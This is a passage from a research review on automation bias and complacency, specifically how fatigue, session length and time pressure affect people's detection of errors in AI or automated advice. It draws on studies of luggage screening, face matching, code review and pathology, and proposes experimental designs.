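A null result from an air traffic simulation for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also fits the idea that competing tasks matter. People monitored traffic with a computer aid that detected possible conflicts between aircraft. The researchers expected them to be less alert than people without the aid and worse at detecting the conflicts it missed, but found neither effect. The participants had no separate manual task to draw them away from the traffic, which may be why the aid did no harm.

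### Complacency as a shift of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, develops these findings into a general account, in which complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives more attention to those only she can do and less to the one the machine is doing. She may then fail to look at the raw information, or look at it without thinking about it, as several Berlin students seem to have done.

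Their review reports that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. This makes sense if attention is the cause, because practice with an aid that nearly always works mostly teaches people that they can look elsewhere. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", but those results don't support it if "prevent" means "reduce", since meeting one early failure sharply reduced commission errors there.

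Eye movements provide more direct evidence. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest. The system is partly meant to leave more time for suspicious images, but any cancer the AI missed would then be among the examinations that radiologists read fastest. The reading times alone don't show carelessness, because an image with nothing suspicious in it is quicker to read anyway. Planting errors among the normal-tagged examinations would show how often radiologists overlook the AI's misses during these shorter readings.

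People who use AI at work describe a similar trade-off. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task bored them or they felt confident in the AI, and spent the time on something else. Many of them, then, chose to shift their attention. But some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, and others described keeping up a long exchange with an AI while hardly thinking about its content. An experimenter who counted messages or approvals would have recorded these people as fully engaged.

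### Telling tiredness apart from learning

By the end of a long session, a person has worked for longer, seen more correct advice and had more practice, so it is hard to tell which of these changed how they use the AI. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when misuse rose over their long series of biographies. An experimenter can separate tiredness from trust by giving some people tiring work that involves no AI, and by letting others get to know the AI on earlier days.

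Suppose that people check drafts for factual errors at a rate of one a minute, and that every AI draft is correct until the planted error. Four groups would be enough:

| | 20 correct AI drafts before the planted error | 80 correct AI drafts before the planted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes of work that day | 20 AI drafts | 60 AI drafts on earlier days, then 20 that day |
| 80 minutes of work that day | 60 human-written drafts, then 20 AI drafts | 80 AI drafts in one sitting |

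If tiredness is the cause, both groups in the bottom row should miss more errors. If the cause is learned trust in the AI, both groups in the right-hand column should miss more. If both are needed, the bottom-right group should do much worse than the other three. A study that compared only the top-left and bottom-right groups would find a decline but couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

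The human-written drafts are the weak point of this design. If they contain errors, people may keep searching for them, and if they don't, people may come to expect few errors in any draft. The researchers could test both versions, or use a different task that is equally tiring.

An easier option is to run several sessions and record how far into each one a person is. Singh, Tiwari and Singh did this in a complacency experiment with 120 people, who had 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation and then worked two sessions of three blocks each. Rest removes tiredness but not experience, so if detection recovers at the start of the second session, the person was probably tired, and if it starts where it ended, she has probably learned to rely on the automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also examined whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

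Researchers can test the same question by comparing rest breaks with periods of doing the task by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that people monitored automation better under adaptive allocation, in which a task can pass between the person and the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning control to the operator at intervals as a known way to prevent complacency. Working by hand is not a rest, so tiredness is probably not the whole problem. A good experiment would give some people 10 minutes of rest, others 10 minutes of manual work and others no interruption, then plant the same error for everyone.

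*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that organisations let people rest by dividing long oversight jobs into shifts, and rotate them between work with and without AI. It also suggests tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less often over time. This is easy to measure, but disagreement should also fall when the agent improves, so planted errors are still needed to find out whether people are missing more errors.

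Varying error frequency makes groups hard to compare, because people who receive more errors also get more practice at finding them and provide more data. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving everyone an identical critical error at the same position. For example, two groups might both see the same false claim in draft 150, after one group has seen 15 errors and the other has seen one. Researchers can then measure how past error frequency affects detection of that particular error. People who have seen fewer errors may still miss it either because they expect few errors or because they lack practice, so researchers should train both groups thoroughly beforehand.

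Researchers usually vary workload by adding a second task or making that task harder. In experiments by Riley, described in MITRE (2021), people classified characters as letters or numbers while correcting random movements of a marker. They could leave the classification to automation that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Riley varied the workload and recorded how many people used the automation. This measures the decision to delegate, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong classification after delegating it.

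The choice of second task probably affects the result strongly. Tracking a moving target requires constant attention, so it competes with monitoring. The Berlin students had only two small secondary tasks, and most kept checking. An experiment should include at least three levels of workload, because a small task might help a bored person stay alert while a large one takes her attention away. Researchers also need to score the second task. Otherwise they won't notice people who keep up their checking by neglecting that task.

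### Long runs of AI output

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted errors in a long run of medical images, text or code from an AI and reported how often people caught them at different points in the session. The nearest evidence comes from people who review AI-written code over several months.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each checked at least ten sets of code changes from AI coding agents. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts.

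| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for AI-written code rose while the rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI's changes did not get smaller over time either. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers were probably inspecting less out of habit, because reviewers who had only learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as thoroughly.

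The comments are weak evidence for this. Reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The coding agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They did find that approval was related to a reviewer's experience and hardly at all to the date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. Reviews also arrived later (a median of 13.5 hours after submission, up from 3.9), but this mostly reflects how long the code waited. The study shows that people became more willing to approve AI code, but not that they missed more errors in it.

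*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looks for habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments. It uses a language model to measure how a reviewer's comments drift over time. A classifier based on this drift had an F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and misses) of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for one based on simpler text features. Drift could be a useful early warning if it turns out to predict missed errors, but comments may also get shorter and more uniform because reviewers have learned to write them efficiently.

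Other recent studies measure errors but don't report when in the session people made them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readers by experience. With AI, readers found 97% of aneurysms instead of 88% and took 136 seconds per case instead of 179. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in the records of an AI agent's actions. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. If studies like these show each person the cases in a different random order, researchers could use the existing data to calculate detection rates at each position in the sequence.

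AI can also reduce fatigue by shortening the work. *Conventional small-bowel capsule endoscopy reading vs proprietary artificial intelligence auxiliary systems* reviews how doctors search video from a swallowed camera for signs of disease. It cites a study by Beg and colleagues in which readers' accuracy declined after just one video. Reading took an average of 56.7 minutes without AI and 4.7 minutes with it, because the AI selects which images the doctor views. A doctor should be much less tired after five minutes than after an hour, but she cannot notice a lesion in an image that the AI has left out, however alert she is.

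### The claim about the end of a shift

People often say that workers miss more automation errors at the end of a shift. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) state as an established finding that people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of their shift. Their only source for this is Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

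The research behind that review supports the first two conditions well. For the third, the closest experiments are the one by Parasuraman and colleagues and the 1996 experiment with a single failure, both of which used 30-minute sessions. They are good evidence that detection can fall within half an hour, particularly when people have other work to do. But neither tested people at the end of a shift, so they provide no evidence about detection in the eighth hour.

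They may even be evidence against the claim. If 20 minutes with a steady aid is enough to make people complacent, a radiologist could become complacent within 20 minutes of starting work, and the rest of the day might add little. A real shift also brings more hours awake, more decisions and a wish to go home. The Berlin night experiment gives some reason to doubt that being awake longer makes people check less, at least when checking is easy.

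The claim could still be true, and it is plausible for tasks where checking takes a lot of effort. To test it, researchers have to follow people through whole shifts, as one study did in an emergency department, and separate the effect of hours worked from the effects of patient numbers and time of day. They also need to know which advice was wrong.

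## Time limits and the stage of the decision they restrict

People near the end of a shift are often in a hurry as well as tired. Hurry is much easier to produce in a laboratory than sleep loss, since the experimenter only needs a clock, but a time limit can restrict different stages of a decision. Someone who sees an X-ray for two seconds has hardly any opinion of her own to weigh against the computer's advice. If she instead studies the X-ray for a minute and then has two seconds for the advice, she will probably ignore it. Experiments that restrict different stages could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about trust in AI.

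### Ways to hurry people

The strictest method is a deadline for each case. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people 5 or 10 seconds to decide whether an X-rayed bag contained a gun or a knife, then showed them the next bag.

Researchers who set a strict deadline must decide what to do with participants who miss it. *Risk time pressure and selection effects* describes a dispute about whether time pressure makes people more cooperative. Critics argued that the original experiments had excluded about half of the participants for answering too late, and that this may be why later experiments failed to repeat the effect. People who answer in time may differ from people who don't, so excluding late responders can create or hide an effect.

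The luggage experiment shows how this could distort a study of AI advice. Rieger and colleagues told participants that a missing answer would count as "no threat". If an aid's advice is also "no threat", a person who runs out of time looks like one who agreed with it. They also excluded three people, all from the 5-second group, who had stopped either answering or looking at any part of the image. Those three may have given up, but anyone who followed the aid without looking would have left the same record. It is safer to count late answers as a separate outcome and to report the results with and without the people who gave many of them.

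An experiment can limit the total time instead of setting a deadline for each case. In *Offloading Score* (2026), people had either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked, with 20 people in each condition. This is closer to most jobs, because people decide for themselves where to save time. But the pressure tends to build as time runs out, so people are more hurried when they reach an error planted near the end than one planted near the start. The study also cannot settle whether hurry increases reliance on AI, because it treated that effect as established and used it to test a new measure of reliance.

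A visible countdown can hurry people even if it doesn't enforce a limit. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) showed some participants two timers while they solved logic puzzles. One counted down the whole session. The other suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. In the second experiment, everyone worked for 20 minutes, and the groups differed only in whether they saw the timers. People without AI averaged 86 seconds per puzzle without the timers and 44 seconds with them. The puzzle timer also kept the pressure fairly even, whereas people who see only a session timer may relax at first and rush later.

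Experimenters can also ask or pay people to be quick. Rieger and colleagues describe an earlier luggage study by McCarley, in which people told to favour speed over accuracy looked at less of each image and moved their eyes on sooner. The effect of payment is harder to interpret, because payment changes what a mistake costs as well as how fast people work. A screener who is paid for every bag and loses nothing for missing a knife earns the most by skipping the search. The experimenter therefore has to set a penalty for errors too, and report both the payment and the penalty.

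A task can also become more urgent partway through. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the timing requirements towards the end of a simulated mission in which people matched missiles to targets. Participants then used the automation more often, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Because the urgency came late, practice or tiredness may explain part of the increase.

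### Choosing the number of seconds

How much pressure a time limit creates depends on how long the task normally takes. Without a limit, people take about 5 or 6 seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, so a 10-second limit should hardly affect them. The logic puzzles took well over a minute, and nobody could have solved one in 10 seconds. *Social-Cognitive Biases in Simulated Airline Luggage Screening* treated 6 seconds per bag as low time pressure. Rieger and colleagues treated 5 seconds as high, but their participants could see only a small part of the image at a time, which makes the search slower. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), high time pressure meant 4 seconds and low time pressure meant 15.

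A good way to choose a time limit is to have a pilot group do the task without one and look at the spread of their times. For example, if pharmacists are checking prescriptions with an AI system's advice, a quarter of their decisions might take less than 28 seconds, half less than 40 and nine in ten less than 70. A 70-second limit would then change very little, while a 40-second limit would force half of the decisions to be faster and a 28-second limit would force three quarters. Describing a limit by the share of unhurried decisions it would shorten makes it comparable with limits in other tasks. The average time is a poor basis for a limit because a few very slow decisions can raise it a lot.

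A second pilot should test whether the time limit changes how people decide, since a limit that only makes them click faster does not count as time pressure. If they open less evidence or make more mistakes, the limit is having the intended effect. If a large share of answers come too late, it is probably too severe.

The pilot has to include planted errors, because wrong advice may take longer to handle. In the luggage experiment, people with a 10-second limit needed about 3.1 seconds to find a weapon, but about 6.5 seconds to decide correctly that a bag contained none. They could stop as soon as they saw a knife, but had to search the whole image of an innocent bag. The 5-second limit therefore cut the time for innocent bags by about 2.5 seconds and the time for dangerous ones by less than one. If an aid wrongly reports a threat in an innocent bag, the screener can reject the warning with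 confidence only after a full search, and 5 seconds is too little for that. Students in the Berlin life-support simulation also spent longer on each reading when they caught a wrong diagnosis. A limit based only on cases with correct advice could therefore leave people too little time to catch the AI's errors.

### Five stages of an advised decision

A pharmacist who checks a prescription with AI advice might go through five stages:

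1. First look: she reads the prescription.
2. Own judgement: she decides whether the dose seems right.
3. Reading the advice: she sees that the AI recommends approval.
4. Verification: she opens the patient's record to see whether the advice fits.
5. Final choice: she approves the prescription or stops it.

Suppose the stages take her 5, 10, 3, 20 and 2 seconds when she isn't hurried, or 40 seconds in all. Different limits then take time from different stages.

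| Limit | Stages that lose time | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prescription disappears after 8 seconds, before the advice appears | First look and own judgement | She has a weak opinion or none, and depends on the record or the AI |
| The whole decision must end within 20 seconds, with the advice visible from the start | Whichever stage she gives up, most likely verification | She may accept the advice unchecked, or ignore it and judge for herself |
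| She has as long as she likes for her own judgement, then 8 seconds once the advice appears | Reading the advice, verification and final choice | She probably keeps her first answer |
| She has 10 minutes for 30 prescriptions | Any stage, on whichever prescriptions she chooses to hurry | She checks some carefully and others hardly at all |

The stages don't always come in this order. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compares two ways of reading chest X-rays with AI. In the one-step version, people saw the image and the AI's findings together, while in the two-step version they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the findings. When the advice is there from the start, people look at the image both to form their own judgement and to verify the advice, so researchers can't tell, even with an eye tracker, which of the two a time limit has shortened.

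### Luggage screening with the advice first or last

The effect of a time limit may depend on whether the aid's advice comes before or after the person's inspection. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, ran two luggage-screening experiments at the Berlin laboratory. Participants worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an unreliable one. Everyone had 4.5 seconds to inspect some of the X-rays and 9 seconds for others. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in the first experiment and after it in the second, where the person then made a final decision.

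| | Effect of the shorter limit on people without an aid | Effect of the shorter limit on people with an aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice before the inspection | Worse performance | Worse performance |
| Advice after the inspection | Worse performance | No clear harm |

When the advice came after the search, screeners seem to have used it to make up for a hurried look. If they weren't sure what they had seen in only 4.5 seconds, they could adopt the aid's answer. When the advice came first, the hurried search that followed still made decisions worse, perhaps because screeners overruled good advice based on something they hadn't seen clearly. These results come from two separate experiments, though, so other differences between them could have contributed to the contrast.

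A hurried person may also keep up her overall performance by accepting more of what a reliable aid recommends, including its mistakes.

In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, and time pressure never improved performance. By contrast, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller had earlier found that operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid itself. Under time pressure, operators in their research followed the aid's advice and did as well as the aid or better.

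The severity of the limit could explain the disagreement. Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to depend on the aid. With a moderate limit, a screener still has time to form an opinion, and some of her opinions will be wrong. If so, reliance may not rise steadily as time gets shorter. It could stay level while people can still judge for themselves, then rise sharply when they can't. An experiment with only two limits would miss this pattern, so a third is worth the extra effort.

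### Measuring how much people searched

In a 2021 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, each of the 45 participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. To look further, they had to move a small window over the image with the mouse, and the computer recorded how much they uncovered. In half of the trials, an aid with 85% accuracy indicated "threat" or "no threat" before the bag appeared.

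The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. People searched faster but stopped sooner when a bag contained no weapon, so they declared bags safe on less evidence. They also uncovered less of these bags when they had the aid than when they worked alone. However, the effect of the aid was no larger under time pressure, so there was no sign that hurried people depended on it more.

Participants had little reason to depend on the aid, because without it they were right about 88% of the time, slightly more often than the aid was. The experiment also provides very little evidence about missed threats, because the aid overlooked only one weapon in each block of 60 bags, and each person worked two such blocks. All of the aid's other errors were false alarms.

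A later experiment by Rieger and Manzey, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had a different result. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical search. According to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people with an automated aid searched the images less under high time pressure, and a highly reliable aid reduced the harm to their performance. Perhaps people cut back their own search only when an aid is clearly better than they are.

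### When people cannot look again

Hua and colleagues showed 129 participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and set no time limit on the steps that followed. After the faces disappeared, participants decided whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

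People gained more from the system when they had seen the faces for less time. They changed their answer in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to change their minds. This could explain the difference even if they didn't trust the system more.

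Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the result was unclear. After wrong advice, the share of correct answers fell by 44% in the 2-second condition, 45% in the 5-second condition and 31% in the 10-second condition. The difference between conditions was not significant, but each person saw only two errors per condition, so they are right not to treat this as evidence that time pressure makes no difference.

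People in this experiment could not check the system's advice, even though their final answer had no time limit. Once the faces were gone, they could only weigh their memory against a system they knew to be right more than nine times in ten. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where their first answer was a guess, and in 7% of those where they had felt certain. The sleep-deprived students who estimated flight distances between cities were in a similar position. The experiment tests how people weigh advice against a weak opinion, and gives little evidence of whether hurried people would skip a check they could have made.

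People again did worse than the system alone, with final accuracy of 78% to 80%. Since they were right only about 65% of the time before they saw the system's decision, they were usually the ones who were wrong when they disagreed with it.

### Logic puzzles under a countdown

Swaroop and colleagues kept all the evidence on the screen, so participants could check the AI's answer if they took the time. Each puzzle gave a sick alien's symptoms and the rules that determined which medicines would work. The AI recommended one of five medicines and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a medicine that worked but was not the best in 20%, and a useless one in 20%.

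One group saw this advice together with the puzzle, another saw it only after giving their own answer, and a third had no AI. A fourth group received a random mixture of these arrangements. The second experiment had 316 participants, who each worked either with or without timers.

| | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
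| Advice with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after an own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| Mixture | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

Overreliance here means misuse, and any medicine except the best one counts as wrong advice. The timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice with the puzzle and by 8 points among people who answered before seeing it. The researchers describe the 8-point increase as marginal.

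This is some of the best evidence that hurried people accept more bad advice, but two details weaken it. First, half of the AI's errors were medicines that worked but weren't the best choice. A person who quickly confirmed that the medicine would cure the alien, and didn't look for a better one, had partly verified the advice but still counted as overreliant. Second, people who answered first had a suggested 60 seconds for their own answer and another 20 to reconsider, while the others had 60 seconds for everything. The extra time could explain part of the advantage of answering first.

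Average scores alone would not have revealed the sharp rise in overreliance. With the advice beside the puzzle, the timers lowered people's accuracy score only from 77% to 74%, compared with a drop from 66% to 51% for people without AI. The aided groups also scored higher than the AI's own 70%, unlike the people in the luggage and face-matching experiments. This is probably because this AI was only slightly better than an unhurried person, and anyone who worked through the rules could see its mistakes.

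The first experiment used the same puzzles. Its 159 participants worked in four 5-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked under the timers stayed fast after the timers were gone, so the blocks without timers no longer showed unhurried behaviour. Researchers who want an unhurried comparison should put different people in the two conditions, or at least run the unhurried part first and allow for the effect of practice.

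Mixing the order of advice causes a similar problem. Without timers, people who only sometimes saw the advice with the puzzle relied on it more than people who always did. So experimenters can't assume that people who alternate between arrangements treat each one as they would if it were the only one they used.

### People who rely heavily from the start

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into a more and a less overreliant half. A person's half in the first 10 minutes predicted their half in the last 10, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted the grouping only weakly, if at all.

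However, people's overreliance on AI when they are calm may not predict their overreliance when they are rushed. In the first experiment, overreliance in the opening block predicted overreliance in the other three blocks only when the opening block had timers. Only 41 people started without timers, so the experiment could have missed a real connection in that group. Still, an employer who tests staff without time pressure should not assume that the same people will be careful in a rush.

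The less overreliant half did better than both the AI and people without AI, while the other half did not clearly beat the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more overreliant half were 55% accurate if they saw the advice at once and 70% accurate if they had to answer first. The less overreliant half were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice at once. The researchers suggest adapting the order of advice to the person and the difficulty of the case. The analysis was exploratory, so another experiment should confirm the finding before anyone builds this approach into a hospital system.

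### Limiting each side of the advice separately

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) tested people on a spatial reasoning task and on estimating the number of objects present, in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (*Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*). People gave a first answer alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer, with one time limit before the suggestion and another after it.

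Shortening the time before the first answer changed how much people relied on the AI, but not consistently across tasks. Giving them longer to consider the AI's suggestion had a clearer effect, making them more likely to follow it. In general, people tended to keep their first answers.

Less time can make people more independent if they have already committed to an answer, because they need time to read the advice, compare it with their own view and decide to change. If time runs out, their own answer stands. Similarly, the sleep-deprived Blackjack players had trouble using good advice when they had one second to respond. In an eye-tracking experiment on spatial reasoning, people agreed with an AI more when they spent a larger share of their time looking at its suggestion. They may have agreed because they considered it for longer, or looked longer because they were already inclined to agree.

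When people see the AI's answer before forming their own, time pressure may make them more likely to keep it. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, and they stop adjusting too early when hurried. *Deciding fast and slow* reports an experiment in which more time reduced people's anchoring on an AI's answer, while Cao and colleagues found that more time increased agreement with the AI. Both results could be true if extra time mainly helps people move away from their starting answer, whether it was their own or the AI's.

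This explanation fits the logic puzzles well, because the timers raised overreliance most among people who saw the advice at the start. It fits the luggage experiments less well. In the 2021 experiment, screeners who saw the advice first did not depend on it more under time pressure, and in the 2020 experiment a reliable aid did not protect them. Looking for a knife may be so direct that people start their own search whatever the aid's advice, whereas working through a page of rules is tedious and the AI's answer offers a shortcut. The explanation also does not easily account for *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts moved further from their own estimates towards an AI's when they were under time pressure.

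### Matching the limit to the question

An experiment on whether hurried people skip checks has to leave them enough time to check. If the pharmacist has 8 seconds after the advice appears and the patient's record takes 20 seconds to read, her mistakes show whose opinion she favours when she can't check. These mistakes don't count as automation bias, because she had no time to read the contrary evidence. A simple way to test the time limit is to tell a pilot group to verify every case. If nine in ten of them manage it, the limit is long enough, and people in the main experiment who don't open the record have chosen not to.

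A total time budget suits this question well because it leaves checking possible but limits how much of it a person can do. With 30 prescriptions and 10 minutes, the pharmacist can open any record she likes, but each one takes 20 seconds away from the other prescriptions. Researchers can then see from the log which checks she skips, and whether she reserves checking for cases where the AI's advice looks doubtful.

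Limiting the time people have before they see the advice instead tests how they treat advice when their own opinion is weak. To test this, researchers need to record people's first answers. If researchers also let people reopen the evidence after the advice, they can see whether people use the chance to form the opinion they had no time to form earlier.

The most informative design would vary both limits, as Cao and colleagues did, with planted errors and a log of what people open:

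| | 30 seconds after the advice | 8 seconds after the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds before the advice | A sound first answer and time to check it | A sound first answer, which she probably keeps even when the AI is right |
| 5 seconds before the advice | A weak first answer, with time to check the record | A weak first answer and no check, so the result depends on whom she trusts |

If time pressure makes people defer more to the AI, misuse should rise and disuse should fall under every short limit. If people instead keep their initial answer, the shorter limit after the advice should reduce misuse and increase disuse, at least when they have had 15 seconds to form an opinion. If they do, the effect should reverse in another group that sees the AI's answer first. This group would need a single limit for the whole decision, equal to the comparison group's combined time before and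 after the advice, so that only the order of advice differs.

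## Time pressure on pathology experts and military personnel

Few participants in the time-pressure experiments described so far did the task professionally. A pathologist who has judged tissue samples for 15 years has better grounds for her own opinion, so time pressure might be less likely to make her accept bad advice from an AI. In an experiment with 28 pathology experts, time pressure did not make them give up correct judgements more often, but it seems to have drawn their estimates closer to the AI's. A similar experiment with military personnel could not show whether they relied on the AI at all, because of how it measured their decisions.

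### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

The pathology experts had to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative, which can lead to the wrong treatment.

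*Stuck on Suggestions* gives the fullest account of the experiment. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Working online, they first made estimates from 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The image and the AI's estimate blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so the limit mostly restricted how long they could look.

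The researchers used a working AI rather than planting errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images, and its answers on the rest were substantially too high or too low. The researchers knew the right answers because every image came from a public collection with labelled cells. Natural errors are more realistic than planted ones, but the experimenter can't choose their number or size.

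### One experiment in three papers

The experiment appears in three papers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, 2024) reports on correct judgements that the AI's advice overturned. *Stuck on Suggestions* extends the analysis of the same data. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the expert and the AI make the same mistake. It almost certainly describes the same experiment, because it has the same number of participants (28), mix of jobs, ages and experience, image collections and number of estimates. A review that treated the papers as separate experiments would probably count the same 28 experts three times.

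| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Confidence with the AI (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.63 |

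### Correct judgements that the AI overturned

In a negative consultation, a person judges a case correctly alone, then changes to a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. In this experiment, an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. For example, if the true figure is 20%, an expert who estimates 18% alone and changes to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% has had a negative consultation.

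These made up 38 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, or about 7%. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make them more frequent and more severe. They were exactly as frequent with the time limit as without it, but the final estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

In a simple example, an expert working alone correctly estimates that three samples each contain 15% tumour cells. The AI overestimates all three. When the expert has time, she moves her estimates halfway to the AI's, and when hurried she moves them 60% of the way.

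| AI's estimate | Her final estimate with time | Her final estimate when hurried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22.5% | 24% |
| 55% | 35% | 39% |
| 65% | 40% | 45% |
| Judgements overturned | 2 | 2 |
| Average error in those two cases | 22.5 points | 27 points |

Two judgements end up on the wrong side of 25% either way, so the errors get larger but their frequency stays the same. The difference could matter to patients because each genetic test has its own threshold, and an estimate that is 27 points too high is likely to be on the wrong side of more thresholds than one that is 22 points too high.

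The average error of overturned judgements can also be misleading. If the expert moved 70% of the way to the AI's estimate, her estimate for the first sample would be 25.5% and would also count as overturned. Its small error would lower the average to 24.5 points, even though she was relying on bad advice more than before. It would be safer to average the error over every case in which the AI was wrong, whether or not the expert crossed the threshold.

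### How firm the pathology result is

The evidence that time pressure made these errors worse is weak. The researchers reported only averages for the 38 cases, without a significance test, and the errors varied a lot from case to case. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent suggests the time limit could have made the errors anywhere from about 4 points smaller to about 21 points larger. The equal frequencies are also uncertain, because with 19 cases in each condition, time pressure could have raised or lowered the true rate by about 4 percentage points.

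The researchers suggest that errors grew because hurried experts relied more on the AI, but this is probably only part of the reason. Average reliance rose by 0.06, which would move an estimate by only 6 points even if the expert and the AI were 100 points apart, while the average error in the overturned cases rose by more than 8 points. Reliance may have risen more in these cases than in others, or the hurried group may have contained more large AI errors by chance.

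The 7% rate is easy to misread because it is a share of all the estimates that experts made with the AI, including the many made when its advice was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for 5 of the 20 images, experts would have received wrong advice 140 times. If they had judged 100 of those cases correctly alone, the 38 reversals would mean they abandoned 38% of those correct judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* compares the 7% with rates of 6% to 11% from other medical specialties, but these rates depend heavily on how often each system was wrong.

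Some of these reversals might have happened without any AI. An expert who estimates 24% today could easily estimate 27% for the same image in two weeks. The experiment had no group that did both rounds alone, so nobody knows how many of the 38 were ordinary variation. Without that group, it is also hard to say how much the AI helped. Experts were more accurate in the second round, but they had already seen all the images.

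Even if the AI reduced the average error, it may have helped less with the decision the laboratory has to make. Correct advice led experts to change a wrong judgement to a right one in 29 cases, but wrong advice did the opposite in 38.

### Whether hurried experts relied on the AI more

The researchers measured reliance with a variant of weight of advice:

reliance = |final estimate − own estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − own estimate|)

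As with weight of advice, 0 means no movement toward the AI's estimate and 1 means full adoption of it. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, a statistically significant difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.48 and 0.54, probably because it leaves out the few cases in which the expert's two estimates and the AI's estimate were all identical.

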